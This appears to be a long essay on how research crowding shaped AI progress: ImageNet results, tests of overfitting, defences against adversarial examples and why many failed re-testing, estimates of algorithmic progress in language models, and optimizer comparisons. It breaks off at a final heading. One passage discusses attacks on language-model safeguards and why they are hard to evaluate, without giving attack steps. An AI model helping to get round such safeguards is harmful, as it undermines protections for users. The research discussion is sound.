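*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, gives the error rates up to 2014. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), gives those for 2015 and 2017. The organisers' slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), give the 2016 rate and the number of entries. One team could submit several entries, and the later counts include other tasks, such as locating objects. The number of teams is a clearer measure of participation in the early years, with 21 in the first three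 contests combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

Only six teams entered in 2012. Five used versions of the established approach, in which researchers design the visual features a program looks for, such as edges and textures, and then train a fairly simple classifier on them. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto instead trained a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features and looks for each one across the whole image. Their network, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters. They trained it in a reasonable time by using graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. They also used a new technique, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that no part relies too heavily on another.

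AlexNet's error rate was 16.4 percent. The runner-up's was 26.2 percent, slightly worse than the previous year's winning rate, so without AlexNet the contest's winning rate would not have improved in 2012.

Crowding did not produce this jump, since hardly anyone else was working on the method. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody entered a deep neural network in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. It also quotes Hinton and two other pioneers, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, recalling that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until then. This was much like Kitcher's fable, in which every chemist sensibly picks the method that looks better. But the contest scored every entry on the same measure, so one team's success with an unpopular method was obvious as soon as the results came out.

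AlexNet's designers mostly combined convolutional networks, which dated from the 1980s, with faster chips, a much larger dataset and a few newer techniques. The design looks a lot like an incremental improvement, but AlexNet was a fundamental advance in its effect, because deep networks went on to replace older methods in most of AI.

### What the crowd added

In 2013, the large majority of entries used convolutional networks, and by 2014 nearly all did. At least eight of the 24 teams in 2013 beat the 2012 score that had astonished the field. But the newcomers' results varied a lot, and one team, which included a high-school student, got 82 percent of the images wrong.

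The error rate kept falling quickly after AlexNet. It fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, by 9.4 points with AlexNet in 2012, and by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 points in the next three years. Proportional falls are a better measure as a score approaches its limit, and by that measure the later falls were about as large as AlexNet's. So progress did accelerate, and the faster pace lasted until 2015. In 2016 there were a record 172 entries, but the error rate fell by only 16 percent. By then the best systems made fewer errors than a trained person, who gets about 5 percent of the images wrong, and there was little room left to improve.

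Estimates of λ, the growth equation's measure of parallelizability, come out too high when based on these numbers, because deep networks attracted the entrants and also made gains easier to find. Much of the faster progress came from the new method, not from the added entrants. Entries averaged 25 a year in 2010 and 2011, and 120 a year from 2013 to 2015. The error rate fell 9 percent a year in the earlier period and about 40 percent a year in the later one, which is nearly six times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Without a correction for the new method, these figures give a λ of about 1.1, which would mean that newcomers helped one another more than they got in one another's way.

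Still, the crowd contributed a lot. The 2013 winner, Matthew Zeiler's company Clarifai, averaged the predictions of several large networks, a familiar way to gain accuracy. In 2014, Google's winning team found a way to make a network deeper and wider without much more computation. Microsoft's ResNet won in 2015. It had shortcuts that carry information past some of the network's layers, which made it possible to train far deeper networks. Transformers use the same kind of shortcut. ResNet is the clearest case of a fundamental advance from the crowded years, and it came from a different organisation than the advance it built on.

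The organisers ended the contest in 2017, but researchers kept using the photographs, usually with a stricter score that allows one guess per image. The best published accuracy on that score has been 91.0 percent since 2022, according to the compilation in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

### Donoho's case for shared data and code

Donoho (2023), a statistician at Stanford University, argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* that people give too much of the credit for this kind of progress to deep learning and too little to the way researchers organised their work. He points to three practices: researchers share their data, share their code in a form that lets others rerun the whole experiment, and compete in public challenges, which combine a common dataset, a numerical score and a leaderboard. When all three are almost effortless, a researcher can hear of a result, reproduce it within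 minutes and start changing it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and holds that a field with only two of the practices moves notably more slowly.

This fits the simple models of parallel research, where a crowd does best if its members pool what they find. Pooling is slow when each team has to spend months rebuilding another team's system from a written description. Psychology is far from Donoho's ideal. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a large replication analysis in which 38 percent of the shared code was unusable, and only 31 percent of the analyses gave the original results when researchers reran them.

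Image recognition had the same trouble before 2012. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues compared more than 60 classifiers from a decade of research in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They used code that others had put online for the deep networks, but could find no public code that matched the published results for Fisher vectors, a leading method before AlexNet. They wrote their own version, and its accuracy was 17 percent lower than the original's. The 2010 and 2011 contests therefore had Donoho's shared data and public score, but apparently not the shared code, and progress was slow.

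Donoho suggests that deep learning itself was replaceable. He thinks that if AlexNet had not entered the ImageNet challenge in 2012, another method would eventually have won, attracted the same thousands of hires and billions of dollars, and improved in much the same way. In earlier challenges, other techniques had already raised face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance. Donoho adds that researchers now know of a more mathematically transparent design that could have matched AlexNet's gain.

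This part of the argument is harder to accept. Researchers later found a rival design, but that does not show that anyone would have found it in 2012, when five capable teams with the same data, judged by the same score, made no progress. Money and attention could have improved another method without improving it as much. Shared code and data are a more convincing explanation of what happened next. One team in six used a deep network in 2012, most teams did a year later, and after that a different organisation produced the best design almost every year.

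### Fresh photographs

All those teams tuned their systems to the same collection of images, so some of their gains might have been overfitting, which would vanish on new images. Recht and colleagues tested this by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs that no classifier's designer had seen. They took the photographs from Flickr, the source of the original images, and used only those uploaded around the same time as the originals. They paid online workers to check the labels, using the original instructions.

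Every classifier did worse on the new photographs. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The following results allow one guess per image:

| Classifier | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

PNASNet, which had the highest score on the original images, lost about six points even when it could make five guesses per image. That drop equaled roughly five years of progress in the contest.

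At first sight this looks like proof that much of the crowd's progress was an apparent gain. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed. AlexNet ranked 64th on both sets and ResNet-152 ranked 21st on both, while PNASNet slipped from first to third. Across all the classifiers, the results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope shows that the improvements from one system to the next were real, whatever caused the overall drop. If researchers had increasingly fitted their systems to the original images, the later systems would have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, and the slope would be below 1, but it is slightly above 1. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the original images and by 28.2 points on the new ones.

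Recht and colleagues did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Experiments on it take little compute, so researchers had probably tuned their systems to it even more heavily. The slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.7, and the best system's accuracy fell by only three points.

Recht and colleagues think that the new photographs were a little harder. They knew what share of the workers had agreed that each picture belonged to its category. When they built another test set from the pictures with the most agreement, accuracy was about two points higher than on the original images. Accuracy on their easiest and hardest test sets differed by 14 points, even though every picture in them had a correct label. This undermines the comparison with people more than the ranking. On CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images as on the old, so a classifier that beats a person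 on one set of photographs may lose to the same person on a very similar set.

The experiment cannot rule out that tuning inflated every system's score by about the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would look the same if it had. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would require a test set from exactly the same source as the original, such as a portion held back from the start. Even if scores were inflated this way, the differences between systems would stand, and the rate of progress depends on those differences.

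So much competition may have done so little harm because researchers effectively ignore tiny improvements and build only on clear ones, which limits how much they can learn about the particular test images. Another possible reason is that they tried many variations on a fairly small range of designs. The contest's large test set, about 100,000 images, also helped. If all 115 entries in 2017 had been equally good, luck in the choice of images would have made the best look only about a tenth of a percentage point better than it was. The gains from year to year were many times larger.

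### The crowd around adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. The most studied version of the problem uses CIFAR-10 images and lets an attacker change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly whatever change an attacker makes within that limit. An ordinary classifier that labels 94.78 percent of unaltered images correctly can have a robust accuracy of zero.

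Adversarial examples attracted many researchers. Carlini (2018), a security researcher, published a reading list for newcomers and a complete list of papers, which had passed 1,000 entries by November 2019. The complete list had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at the university has continued it with a program that picks out similar papers, and had added 2,806 more by September 1, 2026. The total of about 16,500 overstates the work on image classifiers, because many recent papers concern language models. But even the 1,000 papers listed by 2019 are many compared with the few dozen teams that entered the ImageNet contest each year.

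Many of the papers proposed defences, and many of those defences failed when re-tested. A 2017 re-evaluation defeated all ten of the methods it tested for detecting altered images. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and defeated six completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramer, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all thirteen of the defences it tested from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, although the researchers who proposed them had tried to test them against attacks designed to defeat them.

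These counts don't give the failure rate of the whole field, because Tramer and colleagues chose their thirteen as instructive examples, and researchers who look for broken defences probably pick ones they suspect. But *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says other researchers quickly showed that most papers proposing defences were incorrect. Defences also often failed almost completely. In late 2020, the leaderboard at RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* included one defence from ICLR 2020 with a robust accuracy of 0.26 percent and one from a 2019 computer vision conference with 0.28 percent, barely better than an ordinary classifier with no defence would have done.

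### An average and a worst case

The two problems differ in what a score measures. To find ordinary accuracy, a researcher runs the classifier once on each test image and counts the correct answers. This takes little computation, and anyone who repeats it gets the same number. To find robust accuracy, the researcher has to know whether the classifier would still label each image correctly after the most damaging change that the rules allow. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the limit, so the number of permitted versions of one image has nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can check them all, so in practice researchers search for a version that the classifier gets wrong and count the image as safe if they don't find one.

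A weak search therefore makes a defence look better, so a team can get a high score by putting little effort into attacking its own defence. This reverses the usual incentive, since a team that puts little effort into an ImageNet entry gets a low score. It can happen without dishonesty. The team has spent months making the defence work, expects it to work, and may have little practice at breaking things.

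Crowding makes this worse, for much the same reason that it inflates lucky results. If a hundred teams publish estimates of robust accuracy, the highest figure may well come from the team with the weakest test. Others then waste some of their effort building on that defence or trying to beat its score. The ordinary remedies don't help much either. New photographs, which Recht and colleagues could use to expose overfitting, would not reveal that a defence's developers had searched too weakly for damaging changes. An independent evaluator has to try to make the defence fail.

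The field also qualifies Donoho's argument. Researchers on adversarial examples had shared data and often shared their code, which is partly why others could re-test their defences so quickly. But for years they had no score they could trust. A public challenge speeds up a field only if its leaderboard scores are hard to inflate.

### What survived re-testing

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench* to supply such a score. They test every defence with the same four attacks, which gave lower robustness figures than the original publications in almost every case they compared. They accept only kinds of defence that a standard test can measure fairly well, and they invite outsiders to submit stronger evaluations. Where several results exist, the leaderboard shows the lowest. For the best defences, the original evaluations turned out to be sound. The top entry in October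 2020 had a published robust accuracy of 65.87 percent and scored 65.88 percent on the standard test.

Adversarial training is the main approach that has lasted. It repeatedly searches for changes to the training images that cause errors, and trains the network to label the altered images correctly. It was one of the few approaches whose claims held up in the 2018 re-evaluation, and the leading entries on RobustBench build on it. The version from ICLR 2018 had a robust accuracy of 44 percent on the later standard test. In the table that Croce and colleagues maintain, the best result rose to 60 percent in 2019, 66 percent in 2020, 67 percent in 2021, 71 percent in 2023 and 74 percent in 2024.

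These gains are real, though much of the improvement has come from more data and larger networks. The network behind the leading entry of 2020 reached a robust accuracy of 65.87 percent when trained with extra images and 57.14 percent when trained without them. This comparison would have been almost meaningless before there was a reliable way to measure robust accuracy.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary classifiers. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers averaged 93.65 percent accuracy, against 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier, so they made more than twelve times as many mistakes. Part of this difference comes from the choice of network rather than the defence. When Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 robust classifiers in that category with an ordinary version of the same or a similar network, the average gap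 was 7.6 points, compared with 12 points against the best ordinary classifier.

None of the 98 was more recent than 2024, so it seems that either progress on the standard image problem has stalled or researchers have lost interest in it. Bunzel reports a highest robust accuracy of 75.28 percent, while Croce and colleagues' table lists the same model at 73.10 percent. By either figure, the model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

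Unreliable scores explain why so many reported gains disappeared, but they don't fully explain why the real gains came slowly. Between the spring of 2018 and October 2020, the best robust accuracy rose by about nine points a year. From then until mid-2024, with far more papers and a reliable standard test keeping false gains off the leaderboard, it rose by about two points a year. Researchers may have used up the easy gains from extra data, and worst-case security may be a harder problem than ordinary accuracy.

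### The move to language models

Many of these researchers now study attacks on language models, where the same difficulties are greater. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position* (2025) that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. With images, researchers agreed on how much a picture could be changed and what counted as an error. A language model's safeguards are supposed to stop it from producing harmful text, but "harmful" has no exact definition and an attacker can type anything.

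Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can then get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so an outsider may be unable to repeat last month's experiment. And people were still better than automated attacks at finding the worst cases, unlike in the image problem. That makes an easy-to-run standard test like RobustBench's much harder to build.

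Rando and colleagues also give arguments against their own view. The limit on changes to an image was always artificial, and the field may look less successful because it now works on security problems that people actually face. Newer language models also seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that typical behaviour may have improved, but they think protection against a determined attacker has barely improved. They recommend that researchers who want to understand the problem scientifically work on narrow, precisely defined versions of it, so that others can check whether a defence works.

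## Language model training from 2012 to 2025: a few large ideas and many small ones

Every team in the ImageNet contest trained on the same photographs, so a better score usually meant a better method. Progress in language models is harder to interpret because, between 2012 and 2025, labs changed their methods, collected more and better text, and used far more compute at the same time. Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods and data range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold when their margins of error are included, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Depending on which estimate is right, the same progress could have come from many useful contributions, or from two large ones that became more valuable as labs bought more chips.

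### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually express a method's value as its compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs half as much compute as an old one to reach the same performance, its gain is 2. For language models, performance usually means loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it was not trained on. A method's gain may stay the same, grow or shrink as training runs get larger.

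Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the gain for the whole field. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and data, and that this effect grows by a constant percentage each year. At the growth rate that best fitted the results, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. From 2014 to 2023, that adds up to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. The compute that labs used grew about a millionfold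 over the same period.

Ho and colleagues call the 22,000 figure a naive extrapolation. No comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000, and they warn that some methods may help only in large training runs. They also tested for acceleration by letting the rate of progress change once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but other cut-off years between 2016 and 2020 made little difference. The test could easily have missed a modest speedup, but it gives no strong sign that progress accelerated sharply as more people joined the field.

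### Taking a transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the individual ideas behind the 22,000. They began with ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training), and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

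| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for lowering the learning rate | under 1.05 |

Combining these changes yields a smaller gain than multiplying their separate gains would suggest. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the changes at once, the measured combined gain was only 1.33, compared with 3.55 from multiplying the separate gains. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, compared with 21.7 times less from multiplying the separate gains.

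Their explanation is that the parts of a system are suited to one another. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so a test that swaps only the engine exaggerates how much engines have improved. Similarly, someone who combines two dozen small improvements from papers in a crowded field, each real when tested alone, should expect a total gain smaller than the product of the individual gains.

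Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies for what they could not test themselves: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only some of a network's parameters for each token), up to 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total at small scale is about 76-fold, and the estimate by Ho and colleagues is 290 times larger.

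### From LSTMs to transformers

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and stores selected information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can directly access every earlier token in the passage. During training it also processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits graphics processors.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. They subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, which they put at 1.9, and fitted a curve to the best results at each amount of compute, C, counted in arithmetic operations:

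transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The small difference between the exponents greatly changes how much compute each model needs. The transformer needs about 1,700 times as much compute to halve its avoidable loss, while the LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much. On these curves, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

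| Where the two are compared | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|
| Avoidable loss of 3.4 | 7.9-fold |
| Avoidable loss of 2.5 | 29-fold |
| Typical compute in 2017 | about 77-fold |
| Typical compute in 2023 | about 1,300-fold |

The last two rows extrapolate the curves well beyond the experiments, and the last also includes the benefit of a better balance between model size and data. The pattern means that a lab could have adopted the transformer in 2017, increased only its budget, and still pulled further ahead of the LSTM every year. The benefit of the smaller changes does not seem to grow with budget in the same way. A transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093.

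### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other large change was in how labs divided their compute between bigger models and more text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens of text, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into the model. With ten times the compute, a lab would make its model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. The new rule was named after their model, Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the mistake in the 2020 recommendation partly to the small models in the earlier experiments and to parameters that Kaplan's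 group had left out of its count.

The mistake had little effect at first. In Gundlach and colleagues' formula, correcting it gives a gain of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 operations. The gain rises to 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for typical compute in 2023, and would be about 18 times at 10^24. The calculation assumes that labs followed each rule in turn, which is unclear for many models.

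Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. The switch from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan's balance contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else 2.6, including the estimated factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. Because these factors multiply, the fairest way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain and Chinchilla for 16 percent, or 88 percent together.

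### Long extrapolations and a neglected baseline

These shares depend on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extend the curve about 100,000-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total gain could be from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves held fixed at the small scale of the experiments. The two large changes still account for most of the total across that range. In an earlier version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10^23 operations and found a total gain of more than 20,000, close to the figure they were trying to explain.

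The choice of LSTM also affects the comparison with transformers. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain one-layer network, which did better in their tests than a two-layer one. The standard recipe included dropout, and when they switched it off, the loss of one small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. An old method can evidently improve a good deal with more work. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Part of the transformer's measured advantage may therefore come from the number of researchers who tuned it.

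Even if the curves are right, measured yearly progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Suppose a lab trains the same transformer with mixture-of-experts every year, using more compute each time. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency rises about 63 percent a year. Compared with a transformer without mixture-of-experts, it is always about twice as efficient, so yearly progress is zero. An estimate of λ, the growth equation's measure of parallelizability, based on the LSTM comparison would therefore attribute progress to added researchers when it came from added compute.

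*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has depended on scale and gives a formula for an extreme case. If A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms therefore raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, further improvements add nothing until compute grows, much as extra researchers add nothing in Trammell's model once they reach the ceiling on useful effort.

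### Rival estimates of yearly progress

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, challenges the statistics behind the 22,000 figure. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods in any given year, but some are ahead, and labs decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the labs with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes gains from methods to data and underestimates progress. If good methods let a lab manage with less data, the formula overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 percent a year was estimated at 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second.

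Whitfill also notes that β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Ho and colleagues divide by β to get their rate of progress, so the rate could be about nine times too high. Whitfill calls this correction a first pass, and it is probably too large. Dividing the whole growth rate by nine would shrink the 22,000 to about 3, less than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in small models.

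*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research organisation MIRI, gives a much higher estimate. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach a given score on a set of benchmarks. That amount fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, depending on how the analysis combines the score levels. The data are thin, and Epoch AI notes that one score level gives an absurd 30,000-fold a year. MIRI's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

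This measures how quickly other labs can catch up with a result, which can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A lab that is catching up can train a small model on the output of a large one (distillation), and the measure excludes the compute used to train the large model. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. The newer models also include gains from training after the main stage, and Ho and colleagues deliberately left such gains out.

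*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues for a far lower figure. Byrnes, who has no experience training language models and relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, guesses that core methods have improved at most tenfold since the transformer, or about 30 percent a year. Much other work is necessary but doesn't accumulate. For example, if moving to a larger cluster cuts the time each chip is busy from 60 percent to 40, engineers may work hard to get back to 60. They could count that as a 1.5-fold gain, although it only makes the new chips as useful as the old ones.

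As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open-source model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better core methods by 5, engineering for particular hardware by 2.5, and better data by 8. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600.

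For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them, using up to 10^19 operations each. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Changing both gave only about a 15-fold gain, compared with the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied. Patel and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have more capacity to learn from worse text.

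| Estimate | Period | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | since 2018 | about 1.3-fold | core methods after the transformer |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | about 1.6-fold | methods and data, small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 2.1-fold | methods compared with an LSTM |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3-fold | methods and data |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | catching up with earlier results |

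Ho, who also wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a personal best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6-fold. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The lower figures mostly describe better ways to train a model of modest size, while the higher ones also include distillation, later stages of training and, in some cases, the way old ideas give a greater advantage at larger scale.

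### The optimizer literature

An optimizer is the rule that turns a network's errors into adjustments of its parameters. For years most labs have used AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's adjustment from that parameter's recent history. Many researchers have tried to replace it, since a new optimizer is fairly easy to try on a small model and a better one would be worth a lot to a large lab. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten optimizers that their designers reported were faster than AdamW. The claimed speedup was 1.4-fold for one, 2-fold for eight and 3-fold for one. Yet large labs had hardly used any of them, with the notable exception of the training of Kimi K2, a Chinese model.

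Wen and colleagues found reason to doubt the claims, because several papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the published recipe for GPT-3. When Wen and colleagues tuned that one setting for a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW became up to twice as fast. Unequal tuning alone could therefore account for a claimed twofold speedup.

The researchers tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by the same procedure to make the comparison fair. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until nothing helped. They used models with 130, 300 and 520 million parameters and up to eight times the data the Chinchilla rule recommends, then extrapolated from the best settings to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They compared models only at the end of training, because the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in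 a run. They calculated each optimizer's speedup by dividing the amount of data AdamW would need to reach a given loss by the amount that optimizer used.

None of the alternatives was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, such as Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. (Muon came out of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.) Their advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.3-fold in the middle sizes and 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon still had a lower loss than AdamW but no longer did better on benchmarks, averaging 66.98 against AdamW's 67.15. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend to 7 billion parameters and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

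These results put Muon among the incremental improvements and suggest that most of the claimed 2-fold speedups were apparent gains. Wen and colleagues note that Schmidt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 about an earlier generation of optimizers. Around 2020, re-tests in two other crowded fields also found that well-tuned older methods often matched or beat newer ones. These fields were recommender systems and metric learning, which trains networks to judge how similar two things are.

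Later studies dispute that the new optimizers' advantage shrinks as models grow. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon and similar optimizers stay about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, if researchers adjust the settings correctly for each model size. By this account, the earlier comparison was partly unfair to the new methods. A follow-up to Wen and colleagues' work, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again finds a gain of about 10 percent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a version that keeps the overall size of the network's weight matrices constant is 20 to 30 percent faster than AdamW, and its advantage grows with longer training. It also beat AdamW at 8 billion parameters, although the researchers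 chose the settings for both by hand.

Muon may have a different advantage in very large training runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens and finds that Muon works better than AdamW when each adjustment uses a much larger batch of text. Larger batches let a lab spread a training run over more chips, which eases one of the serial constraints that Trammell describes.

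Which optimizer is better also depends on whether a researcher wants to save data or time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's calculations took more than half of that time in these small experiments. Poorly chosen settings also hurt Muon's results more than AdamW's.

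A lower loss is useful only if the gain lasts through the later stages of training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that, once the initial training used enough data, models first trained with AdamW did better after further training on specific tasks than those first trained with Muon. AdamW overtook Muon sooner in larger models. But in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), 1.2-billion-parameter models first trained with Muon scored higher on all four benchmarks after further training, even with eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. So years of work by many teams have produced a real but modest improvement, and its value in the largest models is still disputed.

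### Who produced the large changes

Small groups made both large changes. The transformer paper had eight authors and the Chinchilla paper had 22. Many researchers had been refining the LSTM before 2017, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a large 2016 comparison in which many of the variants brought little benefit. As with AlexNet, the big gain came when one team tried a different kind of network.

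Having many researchers on the same problem still helped to make that gain visible. The transformer began as a system for machine translation, a popular problem with shared benchmarks. On one of them, as Ho and colleagues note, it matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, so other researchers had a clear reason to switch. Chinchilla depended more on compute than on the number of researchers. Byrnes suggests that it came only in 2022 partly because the mistake it corrected had done little harm in smaller runs, and partly because finding the mistake required many very expensive runs.

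Byrnes takes this history as modest support for the view that researchers soon get a method close to its best possible performance. If so, adding more researchers helps little until somebody changes the method. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, everything except the two large changes accounts for only 12 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

That share probably undervalues the small changes. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design made larger training runs possible, since bigger runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or run very slowly. Gundlach and colleagues also say that some of the components they tested save little compute but make training more reliable. If labs could not have trained at 2023 scale without these changes, the transformer's thousandfold advantage depended on them too. Ablations on a model with 3.6 million parameters cannot detect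 this. They also do not measure the effect of work on data, which was the larger source of progress in Patel and Han's experiments.

Most researchers can afford to train only small models, which can lead many of them to favour the wrong ideas. In small training runs, the Chinchilla correction brought almost no benefit, while the new optimizers tested by Wen and colleagues looked their best. A field that compares ideas only at small scale may reward those whose advantage shrinks with scale and overlook those whose advantage grows. Testing at several sizes, with equal tuning at each, can reveal the trend even when the largest model is fairly small, but it is expensive. Wen and colleagues needed 12 combinations of model size and data just to work out the right settings for larger models, and a team promoting a new optimizer has little reason to spend that much on improving AdamW's results.

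## The NanoGPT speedrun, where every improvement is on record

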